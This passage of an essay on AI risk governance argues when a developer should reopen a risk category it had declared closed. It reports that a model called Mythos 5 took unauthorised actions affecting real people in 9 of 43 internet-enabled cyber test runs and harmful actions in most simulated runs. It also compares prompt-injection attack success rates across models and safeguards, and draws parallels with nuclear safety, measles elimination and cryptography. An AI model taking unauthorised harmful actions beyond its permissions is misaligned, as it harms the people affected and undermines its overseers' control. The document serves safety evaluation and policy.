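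The four incidents involved seven of 481 million runs, but this fraction should not be read as a failure rate, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. UK AISI's own cybersecurity tests provide a more useful denominator, since they deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% of those in which it had the chance. The rate for ordinary use would be far lower, but an institution that reports incidents per million sessions should also report how many of those sessions could have produced one.

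Anthropic has since recreated the situation in a simulation and added it to its tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem better, but 30% is still too high to justify closing a category. Anthropic is also unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

### When a new model looks worse, or better

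Resistance to prompt injection can fall from one release to the next, as it did between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the owner of a closed category has to work out whether a worse result comes from the model or from the test. The table shows results from Anthropic's browser tests for prompt injection, with the extra safeguards off. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's results.

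| Model | Date of test | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1 of 148 (0.7%) |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 71 of 129 (55%) |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 11 of 129 (8.5%) |
| Fable 5 | September 2026 | 18 of 110 (16%) |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 7 of 110 (6.4%) |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 10 of 110 (9.1%) |

Mythos 5 looks much worse than Mythos Preview, but the set of scenarios changed between April and July, so some of the increase may come from a harder test. The July results allow a cleaner comparison. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than six times as many scenarios as against Opus 5, although the two models did about equally well in the coding test and on Gray Swan's benchmark. The weakness therefore seems specific to browsing. A developer that had closed the browser-attack category after Mythos Preview and tested the next model only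 on coding would have missed it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so their results offer an unplanned check on how much the test matters. Mythos 5 had a rate of 55% in July, while Fable 5 had a rate of 16% in September. Some of the September requests went to the older Opus 4.8, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since Opus 4.8 had done even worse than Mythos 5 in July. The more likely reason is that the September test used a new set of attacks, which red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then reused on the newer models.

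A change in a test can also make a model look worse. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts beat Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8%, but Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and some requests now went to a fallback model. If the limit had been 3%, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September.

To separate the two effects, the developer can run the old model on the new test. If $R$ is the failure rate, then

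$$R_{\text{new model}}^{\text{new test}} - R_{\text{old model}}^{\text{old test}} = \left(R_{\text{new model}}^{\text{new test}} - R_{\text{old model}}^{\text{new test}}\right) + \left(R_{\text{old model}}^{\text{new test}} - R_{\text{old model}}^{\text{old test}}\right)$$

The first bracket measures the change in the model, and the second measures the change in the test. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the September benchmark, which was 3.8 percentage points better than Opus 5 on the same test. It was only one point better than Opus 5's July score because the test had become 2.8 points harder.

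Some apparent regressions are corrections of earlier measurements. Gray Swan discovered that tests labelled "without thinking" had let the newest Claude models reason before acting, because a default had changed. After the correction, the measured rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 in the graphical interface rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. The model had probably been that vulnerable all along. A company that had closed the category in July under a 1% limit for this setting should treat the corrected figure as a breach, even though the product had not changed.

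Small improvements need the same scrutiny. On the September browser test, attackers succeeded against Fable 5 in 18 scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The breakdown of the Fable 5.1 result is more useful to a maintenance team than the total. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 worked on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which handled only about 11% of the attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded roughly 17% of the time, compared with about 1% when Fable 5.1 answered directly. Replacing the fallback model might therefore prevent most of the remaining failures. The result also means that the owner of a closed category has to keep testing every old model still in service, including ones that customers never choose.

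Results were far steadier with Auto Mode on. After July's clean results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, attackers in September succeeded in one of 110 scenarios for Fable 5, again through Opus 4.8, and in none for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. A claim that the category is closed should cover the complete product, including its safeguards, but results without safeguards provide a valuable early warning. If the underlying model becomes much weaker against attacks, the safeguards have to stop many more of them, and a test with almost no failures may not reveal this until an attacker gets past the safeguards. Fable 5.2 needs its own tests because none of these results carries over to it.

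### Clogged strainers in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have had to reopen a technical problem they had officially resolved. After a large pipe break in a reactor, pumps collect the spilled water from the bottom of the building and send it back to cool the fuel. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps. If torn insulation clogs the strainers, the pumps can run short of water and the fuel can overheat.

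The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed the blockage of strainers by debris as an unresolved safety issue in the late 1970s and declared it resolved in 1985. Its staff had found that a standard design assumption, that debris would block half of the strainer, was unsound because the amount of debris varied from plant to plant. But their analysis did not justify the cost of requiring changes at existing plants. The NRC asked for better calculations mainly at new plants and when owners replaced insulation.

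On 28 July 1992, a valve opened by mistake during the restart of Barsebäck 2, a reactor in southern Sweden. The escaping steam tore mineral wool off nearby pipes, and the wool partly clogged two strainers in about 70 minutes. The plant's designers had assumed that operators would not need to clean the strainers for ten hours. The operators flushed them, and the reactor was not damaged.

The Swedish regulator shut down five reactors with similar strainers that September. The NRC took interim steps in 1993. It did not require owners of boiling-water reactors, the Barsebäck type, to deal with the problem fully until 1996, after strainers had clogged at two American plants. The NRC opened a new issue for pressurised-water reactors, the other main type, in 1996. In 2004 it required every such plant to analyse its strainers, and it closed the issue in 2019.

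The failure happened at a Swedish plant, which made it easier for Sweden's regulator to act. It made the owners of similar reactors fix the strainers before restarting. In the United States, reactors kept running while the NRC worked out whether each type had the same weakness and whether a repair was worth the cost. Caution about expensive repairs is reasonable, since pipe breaks are rare and plants differ, but it delayed the demand for a full analysis at pressurised-water reactors until 12 years after Barsebäck.

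An AI developer can choose the Swedish default when it writes its triggers for reopening a category. Under that default, if an attack beats a safeguard in one product, the category reopens for every product that uses the same safeguard, and each product team can then show why its own product is different. This rule is much less disruptive in software than in nuclear power, because a developer can often restrict one feature for a few days without shutting down the product.

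### Losing measles elimination

Health officials agreed on the conditions for losing measles elimination status long before most countries had to apply them. A country has eliminated measles when no chain of infection has lasted 12 months or more within its borders. International reviewers verify this after three years without such spread, provided the country's surveillance would have detected it. Travellers can still bring the virus in and start outbreaks, and the country loses its status if one chain of infection lasts 12 months or more.

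Canada eliminated measles in 1998, but an outbreak that began in October 2024 spread across the country and caused more than 5,000 cases. On 10 November 2025, the Pan American Health Organization told Canada that it had lost its elimination status. The decision came within weeks of the outbreak's one-year mark, despite the embarrassment to a rich country with a public health system. The rule was already in place, and an outside body made the decision. The Americas lost their regional status at the same time, because it requires every country to be free of continuous spread. A company that claims to have solved prompt injection across all its products faces the same problem, since one failing product makes the claim false.

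Health workers trace contacts and offer vaccines after a single measles case, because waiting for the 12-month trigger would be far too slow. The formal status is mainly a signal to the public and politicians of whether control has broken down. AI institutions could likewise respond to each incident immediately and use a slower, stricter rule for announcing that a category is open again.

The rule also depends on good records. The United States eliminated measles in 2000. In January 2026, a year after an outbreak began in Texas, its elimination status depended on whether later outbreaks in Utah, Arizona and South Carolina belonged to the same chain of transmission. Investigators try to establish this by tracing contacts and comparing the virus's genes, but a missed case can make one chain look like two. Poor surveillance can therefore make a country look better, which is why the rules require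 good surveillance. Similarly, if an AI company stops keeping the records that would reveal an incident, its closure of the risk category should lapse.

### Encryption standards under constant attack

Cryptographers keep trying to break encryption methods that everyone else treats as settled. A bank can use a standard method without employing anyone to study it, while researchers around the world publish attacks on it. Most of these attacks fall far short of a practical break, but they show how much safety margin is left.

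In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that the attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and needs $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, far too many to be practical. But the previous record had stood since 2013, so the improvement is a sign worth watching. The same model also recovered keys for HAWK-256 that would let an attacker forge signatures. HAWK-256 is a version of a signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the discovery did no harm and could inform NIST's choice.

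AI developers could copy the idea of attacking a weakened version. The browser results without safeguards are already a little like an attack on seven rounds of AES, since they reveal a loss of margin before it harms customers. The comparison is loose, because a cipher stays the same for decades and a developer may replace its model every few months.

Cryptographers can also judge a new attack quickly. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, published on the day Anthropic disclosed the AES and HAWK results, explains that they affect no deployed system. Reviewers can reach a verdict this fast partly because cryptographers state the strength of a standard as the estimated computation needed to break it, so reviewers can work out how much a new method reduces that figure. Nobody can yet make this calculation for a new prompt injection technique, so an AI developer would have to run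 tests. The developer can prepare by keeping the test environments ready and agreeing in advance which outside experts will see the results.

Replacing a standard takes much longer than deciding that it is weak. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, was weaker than its designers intended. In 2017 others produced two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2022 NIST told organisations to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first warning. SHA-1 was built into so much software and equipment that nobody could remove it all at once.

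Experience of this kind led to the idea of crypto agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. An AI developer needs the same ability for its safeguards and fallback models. Opus 4.8 was still answering some of Fable 5.1's requests in September, more than five weeks after Anthropic published evidence that Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Opus 5. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep it, such as its weaker hacking skills, but a developer that can't replace a component quickly should hold it to a stricter limit.

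The institution can rehearse reopening a category to find out how long it would take. Once a year, someone outside the maintenance team could slip a result above the limit into a routine test report, then time how long the owner takes to notice it and how long it takes until a researcher who understands the problem is free to work on it. If that takes four months because all the experts have left, the institution should add four months of extra harm to its estimate of the damage from a mistaken closure before it closes another category.
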